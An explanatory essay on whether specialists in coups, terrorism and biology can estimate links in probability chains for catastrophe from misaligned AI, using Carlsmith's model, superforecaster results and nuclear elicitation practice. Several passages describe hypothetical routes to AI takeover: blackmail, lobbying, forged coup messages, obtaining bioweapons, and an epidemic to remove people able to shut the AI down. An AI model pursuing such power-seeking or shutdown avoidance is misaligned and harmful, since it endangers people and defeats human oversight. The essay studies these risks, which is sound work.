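# Can specialists in politics, security and biology estimate AI risk when told to assume a misaligned, highly capable AI?

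## What would specialists be asked to estimate?

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a disaster from which humanity would never recover. One much-discussed way this could happen is through misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. No such disaster has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and every published probability is a judgment. People often make these estimates by breaking the catastrophe into a chain of steps, estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results.

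A chain like this crosses several fields. The early steps concern what engineers will be able to build and how well they will control it. The later ones concern sabotage, seizures of power, weapons, epidemics and the reactions of governments, and most AI researchers have no special knowledge of those. One idea is to give each step to the discipline that studies it and multiply the resulting probabilities. A domain specialist, someone with expertise in coups, terrorism or virology but not in AI, would estimate the probability of the part of the story that resembles their own subject. This is difficult because the specialist would first have to assume that a misaligned, highly capable AI already exists, while a scholar of coups, for example, has learned about coups from cases in which people attempted them.

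### How a chain works

Each step in the chain is a link, and whatever the estimator must take for granted before estimating a link is its premise. The number they give is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Mathematicians write P(B|A) for the probability of B given A. For two events the product rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

and for a longer chain it extends link by link:

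P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The rule is exact even when the events are not independent, but each later number must be conditional on everything before it. Suppose a severe storm hits a town in one year out of ten, and the levee fails in 20% of the years with such a storm and in 0.1% of the others. The chance of a storm and a failure in the same year is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If an engineer forgets to assume the storm and gives the failure rate across all years, which is about 2.1%, the product drops to 0.2%. That is nearly ten times too low, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

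*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller events. An analyst starts with an event such as a loss of coolant, asks whether each safety system in turn works or fails, and follows the branches to a safe shutdown or a damaged core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) splits up AI scenarios in a similar way because assessors can answer specific questions about the parts more easily than one question about the whole.

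An early AI example, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), contains a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an AI seizing control from humanity. The tree has no probabilities because many of the quantities were judged too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

### Carlsmith's six links

Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, did fill them in. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021, sets out six steps, all of which would happen by 2070. Each step is a link, though Carlsmith calls it a premise. The steps end in existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction is one example, and permanent subjection might be another.

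The AI systems in question outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, also paid for a second set of answers, through a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Part of that record is calibration, which means that about a fifth of the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. The forecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. They then argued on a shared platform, where others joined them, and gave final answers in May 2023. The table compares the medians of those final answers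 with Carlsmith's figures and lists the fields that one might plausibly consult about each link.

| Link | What it asserts, given the links above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Field one might consult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | AI research |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | AI research, economics |
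| Alignment difficulty | Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | AI research |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Security studies, regulation |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | Political science, security studies, biology |
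| Catastrophe | That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Moral philosophy |
| Product of all six | | 5.1% | 0.2% | |

The figures are history. Carlsmith raised the total to above 10% in May 2022, and AI has changed so much since then that the numbers for Timelines in particular are of little use as current forecasts. The pattern of disagreement is still instructive. On the three links about AI itself the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith. Those links multiply to 0.418 for them and 0.208 for him, so they thought it about twice as likely that the world would reach the point where dangerous systems are feasible, wanted and hard to make safe. On what happens after that, they parted company with him completely:

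- Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.247
- Superforecasters: 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.005

The ratio is about 49. The total depends mostly on whose numbers are used for the last three links. Combining the forecasters' numbers for the AI links with Carlsmith's for the rest gives a total of about 10%, while combining his numbers for the AI links with theirs for the rest gives about 0.1%.

Part of that gap falls outside every empirical discipline. Whether the permanent disempowerment of humanity would count as an existential catastrophe is largely a question about value, which research on coups or pathogens would not settle. Without that question, the gap is still a factor of 21. The disempowerment link alone accounts for a factor of eight, more than any other link.

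At that link, a political scientist would be told to assume that AI systems can beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, and that there are strong incentives to build such systems. They would also assume that making these systems safe has proved much harder than making them attractive, and that some deployed systems have already sought power against their developers' intentions and done more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. They would then estimate how likely those systems are to go on to permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070.

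Carlsmith's own 40% estimate rests on two considerations, one lowering it and the other raising it. A trillion dollars of damage is very different from the end of human control, so the first need not lead to the second. But a world that has already allowed that much damage is probably not coping well. The second consideration uses the product rule properly, because it treats the earlier disaster as evidence about how competently people would respond to the next one.

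Much of the supporting discussion is about human affairs. Carlsmith considers how a misaligned system might pay people, blackmail them, lobby legislatures, sow distrust in institutions or obtain biological weapons, and cites Russia's interference in the 2016 US election as an example of political manipulation. As reasons for hope, he notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power and that societies have mostly declined to clone humans. Other people have spent careers studying these subjects, and a reader could fairly wonder why an analyst of AI risk should make the final judgment on them.

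The superforecasters do not fill that gap, because none were chosen for their knowledge of the later links. The published results label ten of the first 21 as AI experts and the other eleven as non-experts. In the first round, their estimates for Disempowerment ranged from zero to 70%. Other reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad put the same link at 0.5%, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 95%.

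### What the multiplication can hide

The superforecasters' final medians on the six questions multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole chain was 1%. This apparent inconsistency is partly an artefact of using medians. The middle forecaster changes from question to question, so the product of the six medians need not match the median of the individual forecasters' products. In the first round, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, above the overall median of 0.3%, so a bias that always lowers the product can't explain both rounds.

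Some individual answers are harder to explain away. One forecaster gave 90, 80, 95, 40, 15 and 10% for the six links, which multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall figure at 15%, so the chain did not produce the overall forecast. The forecaster may have included routes to disaster outside the chain, or may have based the overall figure on a general impression and arrived at the conditional numbers some other way.

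Carlsmith anticipated such problems. People may find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier links came true, and so repeat the engineer's mistake with the levee. They may also be reluctant to call any single link nearly certain, so adding links lowers the total regardless of the facts. And a catastrophe could happen without every link, for instance if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, so the product of the links' probabilities is a lower bound. He rewrote the argument with three links and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this removed much bias from someone already used to thinking in six. Low-end and high-end guesses for the links gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%.

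Of these worries, failing to update on the premise applies most to specialists. An AI researcher who estimates the whole chain has at least been thinking about its earlier steps, whereas a virologist who is given only the last part has to take those steps on trust and work out what they imply for virology, where they have never come up before. Jackson and colleagues find a version of this problem among professional modellers. Most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent because dependence is hard work to estimate, even though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

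### Matching links to disciplines

Anyone who estimates every link in the chain is an amateur at most of them, so it makes sense to divide the links among specialists. Carlsmith's later links, where disagreement is greatest, are also the furthest from AI research. Dividing the chain might also protect against a shared outlook, since Carlsmith admits that the people he talks to most about these questions are heavily selected for being concerned about them, and scholars of civil war presumably are not.

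Nuclear safety again provides a precedent. The formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them is called expert elicitation, and reactor analysts have long divided it by subject. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* records one panel's judgments on six questions about events inside the reactor vessel. A companion volume from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers a separate panel with eight questions about the release of radioactive material.

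*Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes the closest parallel, a joint European and American project of the 1990s on what happens after a nuclear plant releases radioactive material. In earlier analyses, the developers of the computer models had supplied most of the probabilities. The project's sponsors wanted the probabilities to come from scientists who studied the phenomena being modelled. One might make a similar complaint when AI researchers, rather than specialists in politics or security, estimate the odds of a successful coup.

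The project set up eight joint panels of six to ten experts each. The panels covered the spread of radioactive material through the air, its settling on the ground, the doses from the settled material, the passage of radioactive elements through animals, their passage through plants, the doses inside the body, the early health effects, and the late health effects. Together the panels received some 1,900 questions. The experts did not need to be familiar with the computer models or believe in them. They gave a median and a range for each quantity, conditional on a written description of the case, and the project staff fitted the answers together. It is therefore an established practice to divide a causal story among disciplines and ask specialists conditional questions without requiring them to master the whole.

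Goossens and colleagues also report that the project asked only about physical quantities that could, at least hypothetically, be measured in an experiment, a rule that would be hard to follow in a similar exercise on AI. One question concerned deaths from leukaemia in the 40 years after a dose of one gray of radiation, received over one minute. The panel on early health effects could draw on data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan and people exposed at Chernobyl. Where human data ran short, its members extrapolated from animals using statistical and biological models. Even so, some ranges were very wide, such as the combined range for the rate at which settled particles rise back into the air, which covered a factor of more than 10,000. Experts told to assume a misaligned, highly capable AI could imagine far more varied situations than experts given a dose and a duration.

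Researchers who model AI risk have only partly matched experts to questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so each kind was rated by between 34 and 163 people. This sorted experts by type of risk, such as misinformation or malicious use, but did not divide a single chain of events into steps for different specialists to estimate. Participants also needed a record in AI research, policy or governance, so a specialist on epidemics without one might not have qualified.

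In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues break scenarios into steps, mainly for cyberattacks. They estimate how often attackers try, how likely each stage of the attack is to succeed and how much damage follows. They begin with attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts to estimate uplift, which is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Because these scenarios still involve a human attacker, the historical record of attacks is a sensible place to start. They intend the method for loss of control over AI as well, but those scenarios would have no human attacker and therefore no such record to start from.

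They also note that few experts know both AI and a given field of risk, so they have experimented with using language models as estimators instead. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report thought that meaningful estimates required both deep knowledge of the domain and enough understanding of AI development, and that people with both were even rarer than ordinary domain experts. If the participants are right, specialists can't give meaningful estimates for their own field while leaving the AI questions to someone else.

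The older nuclear practice offers a less demanding arrangement. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, written for the NRC, describe three roles. Subject-matter experts supply the judgments. A specialist in probability trains them to express those judgments as numbers. A generalist, who knows how the results will be used, supplies background and helps frame the questions. An AI researcher could be the generalist and brief a scholar of coups, who would be the subject-matter expert. The scholar would still have to produce the number, and Kotra and colleagues state that expert judgment interprets existing knowledge, to the extent that any exists, but does not create it.

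To estimate a link about human conflict, a specialist usually picks a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to the new one to supply a starting probability, and finds its base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Suppose half of past coup attempts succeeded (an invented figure). A scholar asked about an attempt next year in a particular country might start at 50% and move down because the army is loyal, or up because the government is unpopular. Every case in the class involved human plotters who needed allies, could be arrested and had families to worry about.

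Suppose the plotters were instead an AI system that can copy itself and may need far fewer accomplices. Some of what the scholar knows about barracks, broadcasters and wavering generals would surely still matter, because the system would be trying to take power from the same people. But the 50% comes from contests between humans, and no past case shows how far to adjust it for an AI, or even in which direction. The security frameworks that other specialists would use have the same limitation. Jackson and colleagues observe that standard cybersecurity frameworks assume human-driven threats with fairly stable characteristics, and do not account for AI systems that attack on their own.

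## What does it mean to assume an AI that has never existed?

Asked about a coup plot run by an AI, a scholar of coups might reply that the question has no answer, because nothing like the premise has ever happened. The standard formula for conditional probability seems at first to support that reply. In 1933 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the axioms that most of probability theory still uses, and with them the ratio

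P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than zero

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses a die as an example. The probability of rolling a 1, given that the die lands odd, is 1/3, which is the 1/6 chance of a 1 divided by the 1/2 chance of an odd number. For the coup question, the same calculation requires the probability that a misaligned, highly capable AI will exist, which a scholar of coups has no particular way of knowing. A scholar who is certain that no such AI will ever exist can't do the calculation at all, because it would mean dividing by zero.

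### Judging without precedent

*What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues that conditional probability is more basic than the unconditional probabilities whose ratio is usually used to define it. Given that Joe tosses a fair coin fairly, the probability of heads is obviously one half. But we haven't been told who Joe is or whether he ever tosses coins, so there is no sensible figure for the probability that he tosses this one, or for the probability that he tosses it and gets heads. We therefore know the conditional probability without having either of the probabilities in the ratio.

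We can't fill the gap by giving a toss a 50% probability just because it either happens or doesn't. Hájek points out that the same reasoning gives 50% to a toss while whistling "Waltzing Matilda", and another 50% to a toss while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". These figures are consistent only if every toss comes with both tunes at once. Quantum mechanics leaves a similar gap. It gives a probability of one half that a certain particle turns out "spin-up", given that someone measures its spin in a particular direction, but no probability that a physicist will choose to make the measurement.

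Hájek therefore takes conditional probability as the basic notion and keeps the ratio only as a constraint. When P(A and B) and P(A) both have precise values and P(A) isn't zero, P(B|A) must equal P(A and B) divided by P(A). Philosophers haven't settled which view is right, and Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that treating the ratio as a definition is still typical. The chain method works on either view, because the product rule follows from the ratio and is an axiom in the systems that start from conditional probability. A scholar of coups can supply P(B|A) without any opinion about P(A), someone else can supply P(A), and the two can be multiplied. To that extent, dividing a chain among disciplines is sound.

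The formula doesn't show how a person would arrive at such a number. The best-known suggestion comes from a footnote that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. Ramsey wrote that when two people argue about whether q will happen if p does, and both are unsure about p, they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing from there (quoted in *Ramsey's conditionals*, Günther and Sisti, 2022). To use Ramsey's test, a person adds the premise to everything else they believe and sees how confident they would be in the outcome.

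Specialists might contribute general rules about what leads to what, as Ramsey's own example shows. Someone turns down a piece of cake for fear of a stomach ache, and a friend thinks the cake would have done no harm. Since nobody ate the cake, they agree on the facts but disagree about the general rules that link eating it to a stomach ache. A scholar of coups has rules of this kind, perhaps that plots tend to fail when the capital's garrison stays loyal. Such rules always extend beyond the cases they were learned from, which is why they can be applied to a new coup. Ramsey also considered people who are certain that the premise is false. He thought the question could then only be about what follows from certain laws or hypotheses. A virologist who regards misaligned AI as fantasy could still answer a question of that kind.

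A premise can lack precedent and still support a conditional probability. Nobody has tossed a coin on Mars, but a fair coin would have a one-half chance of landing heads there, because the reasons for that probability don't depend on the planet. We could also ask how likely a Martian city of a million people would be to declare independence within fifty years. That question is just as meaningful, and a historian of empires would have something useful to say about it. But the historian's rules come from colonies whose inhabitants could breathe the air, and it is hard to know which rules would still hold on Mars. The links about misaligned AI are much more like the city example than the coin toss, so they may be meaningful questions without well-supported answers.

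### Which AI?

"A misaligned, highly capable AI" is also a far looser description than "a fair toss". It could mean a system about as good at hacking and persuasion as a skilled criminal gang, or one that can outplan every government on Earth. A person who adds this premise to their beliefs has to spread their confidence over all the versions it covers. If there are three versions, V1, V2 and V3, the conditional probability is an average in which each version counts according to how likely it is:

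P(B|A) = P(V1|A) × P(B|V1) + P(V2|A) × P(B|V2) + P(V3|A) × P(B|V3)

The table shows an invented example, with one set of weights for someone who expects slow AI progress and another for someone who expects fast progress.

| Version of the AI | Probability of takeover | Weight, slow progress | Weight, fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1% | 60% | 30% |
| Middle | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Strongest | 70% | 10% | 40% |
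| Weighted average | | 10.6% | 31.3% |

The political scientist supplies the takeover probabilities, which are the same in both cases. The answer triples because the weights differ, and how to set the weights is a question about AI. Two political scientists who agreed completely about politics could therefore give 10.6% and 31.3%, and anyone who saw only those numbers would think they disagreed about politics.

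Political judgment still affects the averages. If the scholar halves the figure for the strongest version to 35%, they fall to 7.1% and 17.3%. Doubling the figure for the weakest version adds at most 0.6 of a percentage point. The weakest version therefore has the least effect on the averages, but it is probably the one the scholar knows most about, because it is the most like a human gang.

The earlier steps in a chain of estimates also change the weights. In Carlsmith's chain, the person estimating Disempowerment has to assume that misaligned systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, which is evidence about which version of the AI exists. If we start with the slow-progress weights, and the three versions have a 10%, 30% and 90% chance of doing that much damage, then the probabilities of each version both existing and doing the damage are 6%, 9% and 9%, or 24% in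 all. Dividing each by 24% gives new weights of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. The average probability of takeover then rises from 10.6% to about 30%, even though the probability for each version hasn't changed. A political scientist who kept the old weights would give an estimate that was too low by a factor of nearly three, even if their political judgments were right.

A specialist could decline to weight the versions and give a range instead of a single value, which Hájek allows. Here the range would run from 1% to 70%. That may be an honest answer, but it leaves the product of the whole chain uncertain by a factor of 70. If someone could describe the versions clearly enough, specialists could answer for each one separately and AI researchers could supply the weights.

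### Learning that it exists, or inserting it

Even when an AI is precisely described, people can suppose that it exists in different ways. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022) describes a familiar view of supposing, in which a person provisionally treats something as true and revises their other opinions appropriately. The appropriate revisions depend on how the person imagines the premise coming true.

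Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, give the example of Alice, who works in an office with a fire alarm. She puts the chance of a fire at 0.5%. The alarm has a 98% chance of going off if there is a fire and a 15% chance if there isn't. If Alice supposes that the alarm is ringing as if she had learned it, her probability of a fire rises to 3.2%. If she instead imagines that "a local miracle" set it off and nothing before it changed, her probability of a fire stays at 0.5%. In both cases, she gives the building a 98% chance of being empty soon.

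Gebharter and colleagues build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes between observing that something is true and intervening to make it true. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, give the example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather increases both. Someone who observes low sales has a reason to expect cool weather and less crime. Closing every ice cream shop would also reduce sales, but it would not cool the weather, so crime would stay the same. Pearl and colleagues write P(Y|X) for the probability of Y when X is observed, and P(Y|do(X)) for the probability of Y when someone intervenes to make X true.

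A specialist told to "assume that a misaligned, highly capable AI exists" could imagine either learning that it exists or inserting it into today's world. Learning that it exists would be evidence about the past, perhaps that safety tests had failed or that regulators had missed the warning signs. Inserting it would leave today's institutions unchanged. For Alice, the choice made no difference to the evacuation, because the fire affected it only through the alarm. But institutions could affect a takeover directly as well as through the AI's existence, since some of the same people who had failed to prevent the AI would also have to stop it.

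Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely futures, some with weak institutions and some with strong ones. The numbers are again invented.

| Institutions | Futures | Misaligned AI appears | Takeover follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 240 (30% of 800) |
| Strong | 8,000 | 400 (5%) | 12 (3% of 400) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,200 | 252 |

The AI appears in 1,200 of the 10,000 futures and takes over in 252 of those, so for an observer who learns that it has appeared, the probability of takeover is 21%. If someone instead inserted the AI into all 10,000 futures, it would take over in 30% of the 2,000 with weak institutions and 3% of the 8,000 with strong ones, for a total of 840 takeovers, or 8.4%.

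A chain of conditional probabilities needs the 21%. The AI appears in 12% of futures, and 12% of 21% is 2.5%, which matches the 252 takeovers in 10,000 futures. Using the 8.4% instead gives only 1.0%. A specialist who pictured the AI arriving in the present day would have followed the instruction to assume it exists, but would still have made the total much too low by overlooking what that assumption implies about the rest of the world.

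Both figures are weighted averages of 30% and 3%. Weak institutions have a weight of two-thirds among the futures where the AI appears, but only one-fifth among all futures. Using the wrong weights can even reverse a conclusion. Pearl and colleagues discuss drug data in which the overall recovery rates make the drug look harmful. When they weight the results for men and women by each sex's share of the whole population, they find that 83% of people would recover if everyone took the drug and 78% if nobody did.

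In this example learning raises the estimate, but in others it could lower it. A world that had managed to build such an AI might also have thousands of well-behaved AI systems guarding its computer networks, or have had smaller accidents that pushed governments to prepare. Either would make takeover less likely than it would be today. To decide which changes matter most, a specialist needs an account of how AI development leads from the present to that world, and expertise in coups doesn't help much with that.

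Inserting the AI into today's world is a reasonable exercise for a government that wants to know how its present defences would cope. But how the AI gets there still matters. Pearl and colleagues warn that their method assumes an intervention with no side effects. A drug, for instance, might work differently on someone forced to take it against their religious objections. An AI would also have to come from somewhere, and one that thieves had copied from a laboratory would start out in different circumstances from one that its developers had released by mistake.

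### Unclear premises in other fields

A defender of the proposal could answer that specialists reason from unclear premises all the time. Epidemiologists estimate how obesity affects death rates, although people become obese, and stop being obese, in many ways. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) discusses an objection from the researchers Hernán and Taubman that it is too vague to ask what would happen to people at a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) of 20. Exercise and liposuction, for example, might lower BMI equally but affect mortality differently. The 2016 paper replies that requiring this much precision would also stop epidemiologists from treating high blood pressure, high cholesterol or inherited BRCA mutations as causes, which they have long done successfully.

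That is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfectly precise premise, and in practice researchers do work without one. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases* (2024) estimates how a lower BMI would affect chronic disease in Belgium. The calculation treats every way of lowering BMI as equally effective, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely to be true. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) raises the same problem with "starting breastfeeding", which covers both mothers who stop within weeks and those who continue for months, and recommends a more precise definition.

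The vagueness matters more in some cases than in others. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025), people in a study can have had different versions of an exposure, as long as the differences don't meaningfully affect the outcome. The invented takeover example falls far short of that condition, because its probabilities range from 1% to 70%. Real probabilities might vary less, but anyone who thinks an AI's capability affects its chances of taking over should expect them to vary widely.

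Where the versions do differ, an average can still be informative if the mix is known. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* (2026), a study of people with a form of fatty liver disease, counts anyone with at least three of five metabolic abnormalities as exposed. Sixteen combinations qualify. The researchers describe their result as a weighted average over the combinations in their sample, and warn that it will not carry over unchanged to a population with a different mix. But they could observe the mix, because all sixteen combinations occurred among their patients.

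Like the premise of a misaligned AI, the premise "someone attempts a coup" covers very different cases, from a few sergeants to an entire general staff. But the historical record shows roughly how often each has tried, so a scholar of coups can weight the cases with little thought. No such record exists for misaligned AIs capable of attempting a takeover. Anyone who gives a single number for them has weighted the cases by a forecast of AI, whether or not they noticed making one.

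## Which specialist knowledge still applies when the actor is not human?

A scholar who starts from the record of past coups assumes that an AI's bid for power would be a kind of coup. It might be more like an invasion, an industrial accident or the arrival of a new species, and starting from the history of each would lead to a different initial probability. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group of past cases to use the reference class problem.

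### Choosing the past cases

An insurer wants to estimate the chance that a fifty-year-old Norwegian woman who smokes and runs marathons will reach eighty. The share of people who reach eighty differs among Norwegians, women, smokers and marathon runners, so her chance seems to depend on which group the insurer puts her in. Counting only people who match her more closely leaves fewer people to count, and she is the only person who matches in every respect.

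Philosophers have usually treated this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival accounts face it too if they give any useful advice about what to believe. He thinks there is no puzzle about what the woman's probability "really" is once we accept that probabilities are always conditional. She has one probability given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and the two don't conflict. But Hájek concedes that she still has to decide which one to rely on when she plans her pension.

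Specialists face the same choice. They could estimate the probability of takeover given an event like a coup, or given an event like the arrival of a more intelligent species. Both estimates can be correct, but someone still has to choose which one to use in the chain of probabilities.

Political forecasters often have to choose which past cases to compare a new event with. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor quote him in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their site AI as Normal Technology, and accept that some past cases are better guides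 than others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is accurate enough for insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor consider geopolitical events harder to estimate, and human extinction from AI so much harder that they think no past cases can be used to estimate its probability.

But Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing the whole catastrophe, from the invention of the AI to the last death. A single link in that chain of events covers much less, and parts of it may have nothing to do with AI. Before giving up on reference classes, it makes sense to ask which parts of a specialist's knowledge depend on the attacker being human.

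### Targets, responders and attackers

Some specialist knowledge is about targets rather than actors, such as how a disease spreads or how the failure of one power line overloads the next. An epidemiologist's model of an outbreak includes how many people each patient infects and for how long, but not the motives of whoever started it. Almost all of this knowledge still applies when the actor is an AI, so virologists and epidemiologists would still be the right people to ask how an epidemic caused by an AI would develop.

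Specialists have to be careful with averages. The average damage from past cyberattacks depends partly on which networks human criminals chose to attack, and most criminals want money. An AI with other aims might choose different ones. The targets themselves may also change, since other AI systems might by then be running the power grid or designing vaccines.

Specialists also know how governments, armies and publics respond to threats. Much of this knowledge should carry over because the people responding would still be human, but they would be reacting to something they had never encountered. Coups are a good example because their success depends largely on how people who did not plan them react.

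In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are going to do. In his account, plotters win by convincing other soldiers that nearly everyone in the military already supports them and that resistance will be slight, which is why they so often target the main radio station. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of the book in Good Authority, contrasts this with the more obvious views that the side with more firepower wins, as in a battle, or the side with more public support, as in an election. The reviewer admits it was a mistake to have once argued from opinion polls that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule.

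Suppose a colonel will join a coup only if he thinks it has at least a 60% chance of success (an invented figure). Singh's work would still help to explain his decision if the plotter were an AI. An AI that was good at forging messages might convince a hundred colonels at once that all the others had joined. But once officers knew that any order or broadcast might be forged, they might believe none of them and stay in barracks, and the coup would stall. We can learn from Singh's theory that the colonels' expectations matter, but not which way an AI would shift them.

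How well research on coups applies also depends on whether the AI would need the colonels' cooperation. If it acted through a human general who appeared to be in charge, the record of past coups would apply fairly directly. If the army had already handed most of its weapons over to software, an AI that controlled the software might need very few people. The need for cooperation, which is what scholars of coups know most about, would then mostly disappear. A political scientist can describe both situations but has no special way of knowing which is more likely.

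Knowledge about attackers applies much less well to an AI. Criminologists and scholars of terrorism know what drives people to violence, how groups recruit and pay their members, and which threats deter them. Nearly all of this knowledge depends on attackers having bodies, limited lives, and friends who might talk to the police. An AI that could copy itself would not need recruits in the ordinary sense, and nobody knows whether the prospect of shutdown would deter it as prison deters a person. Some constraints on human attackers have rough equivalents for an AI, which needs electricity and computer chips and may need money to get them. But arguments about those constraints have to start from how AI systems work.

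Terrorism studies show how much can depend on the attacker. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, report that a University of Maryland database holds more than 517 cases since 1990 in which terrorists or other non-state groups sought or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They define a weapon of mass destruction as one that does more harm than all but the largest conventional attacks, and they find no unequivocal case of a non-state group using one. In the closest cases, either the attackers' intentions or the number of casualties is in doubt.

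Part of the explanation is that few people both want to cause mass death and have the skill to do it. To use invented numbers, if one person in 100,000 had the intention, one in 10,000 had the ability, and the two were unrelated, one in a billion would have both, or about eight people on Earth. The two traits may well be related, for instance because the years of training that give someone the ability also give them a career to lose. Ackerman and Jacome discuss an attack by someone with real scientific expertise, which also fell short of a catastrophe.

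Most of this calculation no longer applies when the actor is an AI. Specialists are told to assume that the AI is highly capable, so they don't need to estimate its ability. They are also told to assume that it is misaligned, but its unintended aims need not include hurting anybody. Its aims and abilities would come out of the same training process, so there is no reason to treat them as two rare traits that seldom occur together. The 517 cases are good evidence about people who want terrible weapons, but very weak evidence about how often a capable AI would use one.

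Biologists' knowledge of hands-on laboratory work still applies in part when the actor is an AI. Much of this work depends on skill that people learn by practice and often can't put into writing. Biologists know how often competent people fail at an unfamiliar procedure even with good instructions, and this holds regardless of who wants the work done. An AI has no hands, so it would have to rely on people or automated equipment, and a biologist's doubts about inexperienced workers would apply to its helpers too. The need for hands-on skill is therefore a real obstacle for an AI, but its size depends on how well the AI could guide those helpers and whether laboratories would by then have automated the difficult steps, neither of which biologists can judge from their experience.

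### Adjusting a human base rate

If the attacker is human and the AI is only a tool, much more of this knowledge still applies. An analyst can start from the record of human attacks and adjust for the capability AI adds, as Murray and colleagues do for cyberattacks. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) did the same in a report on lone attackers. Assuming a specified gain in what such a person could do with AI, they raise their estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, which raises the chance over a decade from about 1% to nearly 6%.

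Invented inputs make the logic easier to see. For rare events, the annual probability is roughly

attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds

If there is one serious attempt every ten years and each has a 1% chance of success, the annual probability of a successful attempt is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of success to 6% and nothing else changes, the annual probability becomes 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.6%.

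Dividing a chain among disciplines is meant to achieve something close to this. A scholar of terrorism can estimate the number of attempts, a biologist can estimate how often they would succeed without AI, and experimenters can measure the uplift by giving the same task to people with and without an AI system. Each works from evidence about human beings, and if their estimates are wrong, it is fairly easy to see where.

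The assumption that nothing else changes is the weakest part of the example above. *An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) finds that lone attackers and small independent cells largely match their ambitions to their capabilities. Someone who would otherwise have committed a lesser crime might therefore try to cause an epidemic if an AI made it look feasible. If the number of attempts doubled, the annual probability would be 1.2%. That is a substantial correction, but scholars of terrorism can study it because it concerns how people behave when a weapon becomes easier to get.

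When the attacker is an AI, there is no source for the first number in the multiplication, the rate of attempts. The figure of one serious attempt every ten years describes how often people become murderous enough to try. A misaligned AI might have no use for an epidemic. If it wanted more computing power, for example, it might depend on human workers to keep the power stations running and would have good reason to keep them healthy, at least until it could manage without them. Or it might see an epidemic as the quickest way to remove the people who could switch it off. The rate of attempts could be zero or very high, and the human rate is not a meaningful middle estimate.

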